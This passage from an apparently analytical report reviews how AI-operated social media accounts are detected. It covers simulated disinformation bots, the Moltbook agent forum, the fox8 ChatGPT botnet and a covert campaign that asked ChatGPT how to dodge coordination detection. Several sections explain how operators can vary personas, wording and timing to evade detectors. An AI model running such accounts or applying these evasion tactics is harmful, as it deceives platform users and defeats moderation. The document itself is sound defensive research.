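Other research tests detectors that classify accounts one at a time. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined the records of 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 simulated bots run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The bots' goal was to spread disinformation in six news forums. The model chose which posts to answer as well as what to write, so these accounts were fully AI-operated, unlike the planted Telegram channels.

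Qiao and colleagues trained 11 detectors on part of this dataset, called BotSim-24, and tested them on the rest.

| Information the detector uses | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|
| Text only (one detector) | 50.8% |
| Text and account statistics (one detector) | 67.6% |
| Account statistics only (four detectors) | 71.4–77.5% |
| Links between accounts as well (five detectors) | 72.7–89.9% |

Labeling every account human would be 65.6% accurate, which beats the text-only detector and nearly matches the one that adds account statistics. The graph-based detectors did best, but part of their advantage came from how the dataset was made. The human comments existed before the simulation, so no human replied to a bot. A detector could learn that accounts without human replies are bots, a rule that would be much less reliable on a real platform. As Qiao and colleagues randomly reversed more of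 the links to imitate human replies, the accuracy of the two best detectors first dropped, then recovered.

*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that graph-based detectors also lose accuracy when a simulated botnet's links resemble human ones.

Later detectors do much better on the same bots. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profiles, activity and the output of AI-text detectors, and it classified 97.5% of the BotSim-24 accounts correctly. An existing graph-based method reached 97.0% in the same comparison. So LLM-driven bots do not always defeat account-level detectors, which can learn to recognise a particular set of bots if they have labelled examples of it.

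When Wang and colleagues gave their program only the profile data, its accuracy on BotSim-24 rose to 99.0%. This suggests that the simulated profiles share some telltale feature, which a different simulation might not reproduce. It is therefore unclear whether the detectors would recognise another operator's bots.

Profile data alone also gave 98.5% accuracy on Fox8-23, a dataset of 1,140 real LLM-driven Twitter bots and as many human accounts. But the human accounts came from older collections, some from 2017 to 2019. The profile data include each account's creation date, so the program may partly have learned to separate old accounts from new ones. Several other detectors with more than 93% accuracy on Fox8-23 fell to between 60% and 66% on BotSim-24, even though the researchers trained them separately on each dataset.

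### No direct test of the micro-cluster methods

There appears to be no published test of EagleMine, CatchSync or Fraudar on LLM-driven accounts. The new detectors for such accounts mostly classify accounts individually. For example, *BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classifies each account as a human, a traditional bot or an LLM-driven bot.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing group detection, because it includes UnDBot, a program that uses network structure and needs no labelled examples. UnDBot labelled almost every account a bot on both datasets, and its accuracy was 52% on Fox8-23 and 50% on BotSim-24, where half of the test accounts were bots. Unsuitable settings could produce this result as easily as a lack of clusters could, so it provides little evidence about whether the bots formed groups.

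The Telegram experiment doesn't fill the gap either. Its detectors compare channels in pairs and then score each channel separately, without checking whether a channel's five closest partners also resemble one another. That check might separate a quiet campaign, whose members all resemble one another, from a news channel that resembles five unrelated channels. Telegram channels also have no public follow graph, so the experiment has no equivalent of the fake followers that Fraudar and CatchSync were designed to detect.

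Running EagleMine on the planted campaigns would not be a fair test, because in the real-data setting every channel in a campaign publishes the same number of posts a day, so a histogram of posting rates would put them all in one bin. The invented channels are also only two weeks old, while real operations often use older accounts and can change their behaviour once a platform starts removing those accounts. A fair test would need accounts whose activity the language model generates, planted in a network of real users with a record of who follows whom.

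## How alike AI-operated accounts are in practice

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence on whether AI-operated accounts become alike comes from a small simulation, a forum built for AI agents, and a few networks that researchers or companies exposed. Many of these accounts behaved alike without a fixed script, usually because they shared a goal or instructions. Few operators seem to have tried hard to prevent the similarity.

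### A simulated campaign

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a Twitter-like network of 50 agents, all run by the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. Over 50 rounds, agents could post, comment, repost and follow.

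The researchers varied what the campaign agents knew about one another. In one version, the agents had the same goal but did not know who else shared it. In another, their instructions listed their allies. In the most organised version, the agents also reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on a strategy.

| Measure | Common goal only | Allies named | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
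|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links within the group | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts that went to group members | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |

A link here is a comment or a repost, and the similarity of posts is the average cosine between their vectors.

A common goal was enough to make the agents' text and links similar, even when they did not know who their allies were. Allies' posts made up 82% of these agents' reposts, compared with 18% if they had chosen at random among the other 49 accounts. Presumably they looked for posts that supported the candidate or used the hashtag, and mostly found each other's.

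When the agents discussed strategy, they recommended a unified message, shared key phrases and reposting one another's most successful posts. Detectors look for these behaviors, but the paper describes no moderator in the simulation, so the agents faced no penalty for acting alike.

A real campaign would probably stand out less. The instructions gave all ten agents the same candidate and hashtag to write about, which by itself makes their texts more similar. Ten agents also have only 90 possible directed links, and active accounts can form most of these in 50 rounds. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge this saturation but don't report the link density among ordinary agents for comparison.

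The baseline is also too easy because it combines the campaign's supporters with its opponents, who naturally write different things. A detector has to separate campaign agents from sincere supporters, which is harder, and a single average for all 40 doesn't show how alike the 20 supporters were.

According to the main text, no agent received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix describes the prompt that named the allies as adding explicit instructions for coordination. The rise in density from 0.74 to 0.89 may therefore have come from agents following instructions rather than from coordination emerging by itself. According to the appendix, random draws also determined which actions an agent took, while the model wrote the content. The simulation therefore can't show whether LLMs would choose similar activity levels, which a feature histogram would plot.

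Each version ran only three times. The rise in text similarity from 0.89 to 0.91 is statistically significant in the paper, but the test treated pairs of posts as independent, even though each post belongs to many pairs. The gap between 0.9 and 0.6 is much too large for this to matter.

### Copied text on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents were meant to post, while people watched. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. An owner can give each agent its own personality and instructions. Because the model can choose what to do as well as what to write, these accounts come closer to the definition of AI-operated accounts than the planted Telegram channels did.

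*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days of activity on Moltbook, with 128,906 posts and comments by 6,159 agents. Of these messages, 34.1% were exact duplicates, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. The listed counts for the seven most copied texts add up to 7.5% of all messages, although the paper gives their share as 16.1%. Two of the seven advertise the same cryptocurrency. An LLM writing its own posts would be very unlikely to produce the same long text thousands of times, so much of the duplication was probably ordinary scripted spam that an identical-text detector would catch.

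The other messages had few words in common, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Two messages would score about that if each contained 50 distinct words and four of those words appeared in both. Holtz concludes that the agents were not producing many paraphrases, but word overlap is a poor test of that because a good paraphrase replaces most of the original words. It is also hard to tell whether 0.041 is low without the same measurement on a human forum.

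Some of the similarity came from the platform. The phrase "my human" appeared about 94 times per 1,000 messages. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced the phrase to the forum's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. As with Twitter's 20 suggested users, thousands of accounts shared a trait because they had accepted the same default.

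### Who was steering the agents

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people steered, using 14 days of data on 55,932 agents. Li measured how regularly each account posted by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. Accounts below 0.5 counted as autonomous, and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

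The measure is better at detecting a timetable than autonomy. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The number of wake-ups between posts then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − *p*).

The score is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that stays silent half the time scores 0.71 and is not classed as autonomous, even though nobody intervened. Scores above 1.0 mean that posts come in bursts, but either a person giving orders or a model reacting to busy discussions could cause these.

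Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that people came back first. But Li also attributes a high share of accounts with regular timing in the days after the restart to automatic agents resuming before people did. These explanations contradict each other, so the figure of 54.8% is doubtful.

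There is better evidence that many accounts had the same owner. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

### Different words at the same moment

Four Moltbook accounts posted 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. These made up about a third of all comments in Li's data. The average similarity between one account's own comments was 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar, at 0.160, so a detector based on text similarity would not have flagged them.

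On 877 posts, more than one of the four accounts commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a new post, so if each had responded independently, with exponentially distributed delays, the median gap would have been about eight minutes.

Li concludes that one person ran all four. That is likely, but separately run accounts would also arrive together if they checked the same list of new posts at the same moments. It is unknown whether an LLM chose the posts to comment on, and the varied wording could also have come from a large stock of prepared texts. Four accounts that write a third of a forum's comments are easy to notice anyway. The case is still useful because the accounts' timing matched even though their wording varied.

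### Groups of agents on Moltbook

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) linked agents that had posted in the same topic forums, giving less weight to large forums. Among the 100 most connected agents, 14 that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano formed a near-clique, with almost every pair linked. Since 88.3% of all posting agents used only one forum, a group that posts in the same few cryptocurrency forums is unusual. Names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot also made the group's purpose clear. The accounts could belong to one owner or to several enthusiasts, and the paper does not establish which.

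Price and colleagues also computed hubness and authority from the comments. No agent ranked in the top 20 for both. A plot of the two scores has dense bands along both axes. These bands consist of accounts that post without commenting, or comment without attracting comments, and so have exactly zero for one of the scores. They are not lockstep groups, so a program that searched this plot for micro-clusters would have to exclude them first.

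In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked directly for coordination episodes, which they defined as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes. They found 5,479 on posts over 30 days. The average episode involved 8.78 agents and lasted four minutes.

On Moltbook, such a burst can occur without coordination. Holtz found that the first comment typically arrived within 24 seconds and that the average post drew 7.7 direct replies, so five agents that happened to read the same new post could easily produce one. Mukherjee and colleagues report that posts with episodes had about six times the early engagement of similar posts without them. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because an episode is itself a burst of early engagement.

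The dataset is also incomplete. It contains 101,500 comments from 30 days, fewer than Holtz collected in three and a half days. The 13 episodes on comments average 4.15 agents, below the stated minimum of five, so the published settings cannot apply to all the counts. The labels for coordinated agents come from the forum's spam flags and from bursts of activity, and Mukherjee and colleagues call them weak. Reproducing those labels would show only that a detector can find spam that attracts quick responses.

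### Are AI agents unlike people as a group?

A detector could work without looking for small groups if AI agents as a population linked to one another differently from people. Hou and Ji (2026) compared the 17,417 agents on the forum Moltbook with published figures for human networks in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*. Moltbook had about as many links as a human network of its size, but its agents formed unusually tight local neighbourhoods, rarely returned one another's attention, and concentrated their comments on a few accounts.

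The gap between agents and humans in how often they return links depends on which comments are counted. Price and colleagues found that agents returned about 1% of links, while Holtz found 19.7%. Holtz included replies to comments and covered only the first days, whereas Price and colleagues counted only direct comments on posts. Estimates for human networks also vary. Li gives 20 to 30%, and Holtz cites 30 to 70%. A rule that treats one-sided interaction as a sign of AI would therefore give very different results depending on the data.

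Moltbook is weak evidence about covert accounts. Its agents were openly AI, so an owner gained little by making them behave like people, and the forum's instructions encouraged shared habits. The copied advertisements show what careless operators do. An operator who expects Facebook or X to remove accounts that look alike has a reason to vary them, and Moltbook can't show how similar the varied accounts would still be.

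The forum could also understate how alike AI-operated accounts are. Its agents belonged to thousands of owners with different aims, so they may be less alike than accounts that one operator runs for one purpose. Hou and Ji warn that people set the agents' prompts and goals, and that the network reflects those choices as well as the models.

### The fox8 network

The accounts in the Fox8-23 dataset pretended to be people, using stolen selfies and invented personas. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found them on Twitter because they had tweeted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. Those refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model" at the time, and a search for that phrase returned 9,112 accounts that had tweeted it. A check of 100 of these accounts suggested that about three-quarters belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

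Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites. The researchers found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them and named the group fox8 after one of the sites. All three sites posed as news outlets, shared an IP address, and were registered within two days of each other in February 2023.

The shared task made the group detectable, although on average only about 3% of an account's tweets linked to one of the sites. The quiet Telegram campaigns devoted a larger share of their posts to the campaign, about 9%, but were much harder to find because two posts about the same news can have similar meanings by chance, while an obscure web address is a precise match. The researchers learned which addresses to look for only because some accounts had posted refusals by mistake. Members that never posted a refusal are missing from the 1,140, so the network may have been larger.

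Accounts in the group followed about 13.5 other members on average, with a standard deviation of 5 to 6. Normal follower counts are far more uneven. If each follow had gone to a randomly chosen member, the standard deviation would have been about 3.7, so the observed spread is close to random. This fits the researchers' suspicion that a single probabilistic program set all the accounts' activity. Members also replied to one another more than ten times as often as accounts in a comparison group did.

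A search for dense blocks would probably have missed this follow network, although Yang and Menczer call it very dense. The fox8 accounts stand out only after someone has separated them from the rest of the network. Fraudar would count each account once as a follower and once as a target, giving about 15,400 links over 2,280 nodes, a density of about 7. The block Fraudar found on the 2009 Twitter graph had a density of about 1,400.

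### Did fox8 form a micro-cluster?

Yang and Menczer also drew a heatmap, which is rare in work on LLM-driven accounts. Its axes are the shares of original tweets, replies and reposts in each account's activity, so all accounts fall inside a triangle. They report that the bots occupy a confined region, which resembles a micro-cluster, while human accounts spread out.

The published figures suggest a looser grouping. The standard deviations of the bots' three shares are between 21 and 23 percentage points, close to the 23.6 points for accounts scattered evenly over the entire triangle. The bots may have had a dense core with many outliers, but they cannot all have been close together. The human accounts also came from older collections and appear in a separate plot, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bots would be separate from real users on a single histogram.

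Follower counts were more uniform, with an average of 74 and a standard deviation of 37, but such counts are well within the normal range for Twitter users. The fox8 accounts were similar to each other on this feature but not rare, so they would have been hard to pick out from millions of other small accounts in a histogram of follower counts. Most were also more than seven years old, so a search for recent sign-ups would have missed them.

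### How detectors of the time scored fox8

Botometer, a program that rated Twitter accounts using more than 1,000 features, identified almost none of the fox8 accounts as bots. It was trained on examples that predate ChatGPT. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave scores near zero even to the tweets containing a refusal.

OpenAI's text classifier did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over an account's tweets. The bots averaged 57.7 and the human accounts 48.6, and the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84 on a dataset that was half bots. But on a random sample of 1,986 Twitter accounts, the same threshold flagged 815, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few suspicious. Some scored high because they tweeted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

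All three tools date from 2023 or earlier, and TRACE-Bot has since classified the same dataset almost perfectly after training on part of it, so these results are a poor guide to current detectors. The links mattered because the tools missed the accounts when judging them one at a time, but comparing what the accounts promoted exposed them.

Fox8 was probably only partly run by a language model. Yang and Menczer believe that fixed rules determined how often the accounts posted, replied and reposted, while ChatGPT wrote the text. If so, the regular follow network reflects the operator's script and is not evidence of how alike accounts would be if a model chose their actions.

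### Networks that companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a covert operation as the model provider saw it. The operators of a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, asked for comments and cartoons claiming that AI data centres raise Americans' electricity bills. Accounts on X that OpenAI considers likely inauthentic then posted the results with hashtags such as #capacityauction. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts.

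Unlike those on Moltbook, the operators in this case tried to hide. They had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed lifelike personas, backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect coordination. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. Even so, their posts on X shared the same message, rare hashtags and cartoon style. The operators had planned to make the accounts look like different people, but the task still required common content.

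OpenAI could connect the text to its own model because it had the prompts, which show that people decided what to ask for. The code for managing interactions suggests that software did some of the other work, but there is no sign that a model chose the accounts' actions. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned a second operation, which made posts and cartoons about US tariffs, and that neither operation appears to have been effective.

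In late August, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their reach or what the other accounts were doing. The coverage also leaves out how X found the farm. Only 0.1% of the accounts had posted about data centres, so X presumably connected them through something else, perhaps their internet addresses or devices.

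A researcher outside X checked a small part of the claim. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots, in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

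That is too little activity for most of the methods described so far. CatchSync needs perhaps 20 links per account, and a posting rhythm can't be estimated from three posts. One rare hashtag used within a few days was enough to group the accounts, just as three websites were enough to group the fox8 accounts. The hashtag also appears in OpenAI's case, so the two reports probably describe the same operation, but neither company has confirmed this.

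Some of the posts carried AI-generated cartoons, which again shows only that AI made the content. X has published nothing to suggest that a model ran the 200 accounts or the other 199,800. These cases are also a biased sample. Fox8 was found because it posted refusals, and the data-centre campaign because it used a company's own chatbot. A careful operator with a private model would have avoided both mistakes.

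### Same model, different instructions

The simulation by Orlando and colleagues suggests that instructions affect how alike accounts are more than a shared model does. The same model ran all 50 agents, yet the average similarity between posts was about 0.62 for the ordinary agents and about 0.90 for the campaign agents. The ordinary agents' posts varied more because those agents had different profiles and opinions, whereas the campaign agents shared a goal. An operator may therefore be able to make accounts less alike without changing models.

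The Telegram simulation is compatible with Orlando and colleagues' results, even though one model imitating 100 different channels made them about 40 times as similar as the real ones, because the simulated channels all reacted to the same headlines. Orlando and colleagues also have no human baseline, so even 0.62 might be high compared with real people discussing an election. Using a single model can make all the accounts somewhat alike, and a common goal can make them more so.

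An operator can remove some of this similarity by giving each account its own persona, sources and subjects. The four Moltbook accounts show that text can be more varied than usual even at tens of thousands of comments per account. But the Telegram campaigns in which every channel had its own persona were still easy to find by the meaning of their posts at four campaign posts a day, because each persona restated the same claim. Using several models might vary the style further, but the posts would still have to make the same claim. Neither simulation used several models, so the benefit is unknown.

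Varying an account's text also doesn't change its targets, and an operator who spreads those targets over more accounts faces the trade-off between reach and density. Similarity that comes from the model itself is a less dependable signal, because it weakens as ordinary users start writing with the same models.

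## Adapting the detection procedure to AI-operated accounts

An operator can give AI-operated accounts different words, personas and hobbies, so a detector should focus on what the accounts must still share. This changes which features it measures, how it groups accounts and what evidence it combines. No published test covers all three changes together, and the evidence for each comes mostly from scripted, simulated or planted accounts.

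### Measuring the task over weeks

The most useful features describe what an account promotes: whom it follows or reposts, which products it reviews, which web addresses it links to and which claims it repeats. Links to three obscure websites were enough to expose the fox8 network, and comparing posts by meaning detected every planted Telegram campaign with four campaign posts a day.

However, sincere supporters promote the same things. Giving rare targets and claims more weight helps, but a claim's rarity depends on the news. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels in *TeleTwin* posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, roughly ten times the daily median for that summer. A detector should therefore weight each claim by how rare it was that day.

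Short time windows produce both false positives and false negatives. Among the real Telegram channels, a tenth of all forwards came within about two minutes of the original post, and half came within about two hours. A detector that looks for reactions within two minutes would flag many ordinary channels and miss an operation that waits an hour.

A longer record makes weak overlaps detectable. Suppose two unrelated accounts would promote the same obscure target about once a week by chance, and two accounts run by the same operation match one extra time a week. After one week, the excess is one match, which is also the standard deviation of the chance matches. After 16 weeks, the excess is 16 matches and the standard deviation is 4, so the pair stands out by four standard deviations.

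An operation runs for months before this detector finds it. If the operator abandons each account after a few posts, the accounts never build up the record the detector needs. A platform should therefore also run a fast detector for copied text and sudden bursts of activity.

### Comparing targets instead of accounts

Ban and colleagues designed FraudTrap for loosely synchronised groups, in which each account serves only some of the customers. Two accounts in such a group may have no customer in common, but two customers who each buy 200 followers from the same pool will probably share some of them. FraudTrap therefore measures the similarity of two targets (here, customers) as the number of accounts linked to both, divided by the number linked to either.

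If each account follows *s* of *m* customers at random, a follower of one customer also follows any given other customer with probability *p* = (*s* − 1)/(*m* − 1). If the customers have no other followers, their similarity is about

*p* / (2 − *p*).

The table applies this to the earlier example of 20 customers with 200 fake followers each.

| Customers per account | Fake accounts | Customers shared by two accounts | Followers shared by two customers | Similarity of two customers |
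|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 400 | 5 | 95 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 800 | 1.25 | 42 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 11 | 0.03 |

In a network of a million accounts, two unrelated targets with 200 followers each would share 0.04 followers on average by chance, so even the 11 in the last row are far more than chance would explain. The signal disappears only when each account serves a single customer.

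Real followers dilute this similarity, however. If each customer also had 1,800 real followers, the similarity in the second row would fall from 0.31 to about 0.02. Real targets also share audiences for innocent reasons, as two bands from the same town do.

In an example from Ban and colleagues, doubling the number of fake accounts while keeping the number of links the same lowers the average similarity from 0.506 to 0.251. (The formula above gives 0.42 and 0.17.) This contradicts their claim that spreading the links over more accounts affects the comparison of targets only slightly. The method's real advantage is that two targets ordinarily have no accounts in common. In four public datasets that they checked, fewer than 0.3% of target pairs shared any account.

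FraudTrap works in five steps:

1. It removes the most popular targets, which are seldom fraudulent and share followers with almost everything.
2. It links the remaining targets by their similarity.
3. It gives each target its own label, then lets each target repeatedly adopt the label with the most support among its neighbours. Only the three most similar neighbours with each label count.
4. It scores each group by multiplying the average similarity, the average number of shared accounts and the number of targets.
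5. It flags the accounts linked to several targets in the highest-scoring groups.

Counting only the three most similar neighbours defends against camouflage, which creates many weak similarities between customers and ordinary targets. In a test with 20 camouflage reviews per fake account, counting all neighbours gave a ROC-AUC of 0.76. Counting only the most similar neighbour gave 0.99 but split the group into ten pieces. Counting three gave 0.998 and kept the group whole.

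For the main test, the researchers added 200 fake accounts and 50 fake products to Amazon reviews of office products. FraudTrap still reached an F1 score of 0.97 when each fake account reviewed only about five of the 50 fake products. Fraudar did much worse at such low rates, even without camouflage. A broader test used six sets of Amazon reviews, with five groups planted in each. FraudTrap's ROC-AUC for fake accounts ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, and Fraudar's ranged from 0.72 to 0.90.

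FraudTrap's advantage almost vanished on three sets of Yelp restaurant reviews in which no fake reviews had been planted for the test. It beat the best competing method by less than 0.01 or tied with it. The test was also crude, because a restaurant counted as fraudulent if it had more than 40 fake reviews, which favours any method that ranks restaurants with many reviews highly.

The paper's main example of loose synchrony is also doubtful. Ban and colleagues describe 3 million fake accounts on Weibo that followed only 20 users. But these are apparently the Twitter accounts described earlier, and most of those were probably real newcomers.

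A feature histogram could also plot each account's out-degree against the average similarity of its ten most similar pairs of targets. If an account serves five of the 20 customers, those five form ten pairs with an average similarity of 0.12, however many ordinary accounts it also follows. People with a strong interest in one subject would also score high. Nobody appears to have tested this histogram.

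### Combining signals

A detector can combine several kinds of action, such as reposts, links and replies. Iannucci and colleagues show that if a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* independent kinds of action, adding the scores lowers the signal needed in each by a factor of √*M*. With seven kinds, the signal needed in each to detect a group of 20 among a million accounts falls from 1.5 to 0.57.

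The gain was smaller in their data on 26 real operations. On average, a pair of accounts had something in common in only 1.34 of the seven kinds, and different members of an operation took part in different kinds. Adding up the scores also made it harder to identify the members. The median F1 score was between 0.02 and 0.39 for the combined scores, depending on the model of chance, and between 0.37 and 0.69 for the single kinds with a strong enough signal. The comparison is not quite even, because the combined scores covered more accounts. Still, it seems safer to search each signal separately and combine the evidence after finding a group.

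TRACE-Bot instead combines signals for individual accounts. Wang and colleagues use GPT-2, an early language model, to turn the text of an account's profile into a vector. A second part of the program processes numbers, including follower counts and the scores that two AI-text detectors give the account's posts. It also writes the account's history as a string of letters for original posts, reposts and replies, then compresses the string, which shrinks more when the account's behaviour is repetitive.

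The table shows the accuracy with different parts of the data.

| Data used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Actions and posts | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Actions, posts and profiles | 98.5% | 97.5% |

Combining actions with posts helped detect the real fox8 bots but not the simulated ones. The high totals depend on the profiles, which may differ between bots and people because of how the datasets were made.

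Wang and colleagues did not test TRACE-Bot on unseen campaigns or models. They split each dataset at random, so the test bots came from the same network or simulation as the training bots. Training on one dataset and testing on the other would have been a simple first check. They also list BotSim-24 as 1,000 people and 1,906 bots, roughly the reverse of the counts its creators give. If the labels are swapped, the precision and recall published for bots are those for people.

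In *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) test FraudSquad, which detects fake reviews by combining their text with links between them. They chose 500 low-rated Amazon products and had three LLMs each write five positive reviews for every product. They then assigned the fake reviews to existing accounts, only two per account, as if an operator had hijacked the accounts.

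FraudSquad turns each review into a vector and links reviews that have the same author, or that concern the same product and share a star rating or a month. A graph neural network, which learns from each review and the reviews linked to it, then classifies the reviews. With labels for 1% of the reviews, about 25 of them fake, FraudSquad reached a precision of 89 to 92% and a recall of 96 to 99%. Only 2.8% of all reviews were fake and it flagged 3%, so its precision could not have been much above 93%.

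These results don't cover unseen models or campaigns either. The researchers trained and tested FraudSquad on reviews that the same model wrote from the same prompt. Every fake review also gave five stars and appeared within five days of the product's first real review, a schedule FraudSquad could learn. On hotel reviews that Yelp filtered out, which the researchers treat as human-written spam, its precision was 34% and its recall 38%.

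*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) describes a similar combination for detecting fake profiles that manipulate product recommendations. It reports an average F1 score of 0.87 over five kinds of attack and four datasets. On one attack by LLM agents, adding links and timing to text raised the score 10.9 percentage points above that of the best text-only detector.

An LLM can also review difficult cases. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so platforms use one mainly for cases that smaller models can't classify confidently. Unfamiliar material makes this more expensive because more cases go to the LLM. In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026), a small classifier passed on about 48% of reviews from unfamiliar domains,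 which fell to 21% after further training.

### Records that only the platform has

Sign-up records, devices and network addresses can expose an account before it has posted anything. Ban and colleagues tested this on 26,000 sign-ups at a large e-commerce site, which had tracked the accounts for several months to see which committed fraud. Their method, FraudTrap, treated each sign-up as a target and linked sign-ups that shared a block of internet addresses or the first digits of a phone number.

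| Shared resource | Fraudar | FraudTrap | FraudTrap with sign-up times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address block | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Phone prefix | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The figures are ROC-AUC scores. Phone prefixes were much more informative than addresses, perhaps because many unrelated people share an address block. FraudTrap also found a group of 75 fraudulent accounts that the other methods missed. But about 38% of the sign-ups in this dataset were fraudulent, so precision would be much lower on a platform where fraud is rare.

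These records also connect accounts that people keep apart for good reasons. A nurse might use one account professionally and another to criticise the hospital anonymously, and using both on the same phone would link them. A platform can reduce this risk by replacing each address or device number with a code, since the detector only needs to match accounts that share one. The code must depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone with the list could recover IPv4 addresses by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities. Deleting the records after a few weeks also protects users, but it limits the history available to a slow detector.

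Outside researchers rarely see any of this. *TeleTwin* notes that Telegram doesn't publish data on the channels it removes. Schroeder and colleagues recommend secure environments in which approved researchers can analyse platform data. A platform could, for example, run a researcher's program on its own computers and release only totals. This protects users, but the researcher has to trust that the data are complete. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms make money from, so there is also a case for independent audits.

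### Raising the cost of an account

A higher cost per account makes it more expensive to spread a task across many accounts. At the 2013 prices of 0.4 to 2.2 cents per follow, an account with a one-off fee of $1 would have to deliver between 46 and 250 follows to recover the fee. This encourages sellers to use each account for many customers, which makes the accounts easier to detect. The fee does little against political operations, which could open 2,000 accounts for $2,000, or against operators who hijack existing accounts.

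Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees and stronger proof that a real person controls an account. They note that millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks put privacy at risk, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Having to give their real names may also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. As a compromise, they propose letting people post anonymously after verification, with repeated checks to limit hijacking. Anonymity then depends on whoever holds the record linking the person to the account, unless cryptography hides that link from them too.

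Even a small fee excludes some people, and paying it usually leaves a record of the payer's identity. A platform could instead charge or verify users only when they try to do something operators depend on, such as following hundreds of people in their first week. This spares most newcomers, but operators can avoid the check by growing their accounts slowly.

### A stress test

A builder can measure how much variation a detector can tolerate by planting artificial groups in real data, without posting anything on the live platform. High accuracy on a published dataset doesn't show this tolerance, so a buyer can ask the vendor for the results of the planted-group test.

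1. *Fix the threshold first.* Run the detector on earlier weeks without planted groups, and choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of flags, such as 0.1% of accounts.
2. *Plant groups with increasing variation.* Vary the wording, then the personas and timing, then the side activity, and finally the number of shared targets. Keep the task constant by adding accounts when each one does less.
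3. *Add decoys.* These are accounts whose posts the same LLM writes but which share no task. A detector that flags them as often as the planted groups has learned to recognise AI writing, not coordination.
4. *Hold something back.* Keep at least one language model and one kind of campaign out of all training and tuning.
5. *Repeat each level about 30 times.* If a detector finds all of three planted groups, it could still miss up to 63% of such groups (at 95% confidence). If it finds all of 30, the limit is just under 10%.
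6. *Count false flags separately for each community.* Include activists, fan clubs and people who write in a second language. Even with no false flags, a community needs about 3,000 accounts to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

In *TeleTwin*, small changes to the prompt moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, compared with about 10% in the real channels, so the researchers set the forwarding rate outside the model. A test of AI-operated accounts should also include some planted accounts for which the model chooses the actions, including when to forward, since accounts with the same prompt might settle on a similar and unusual forwarding rate.

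Recall must count every planted account, including any removed before clustering. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) notes that filtering out users with little shared activity also removes some who are coordinated. If recall excludes these accounts, a detector can score higher by discarding the difficult cases.

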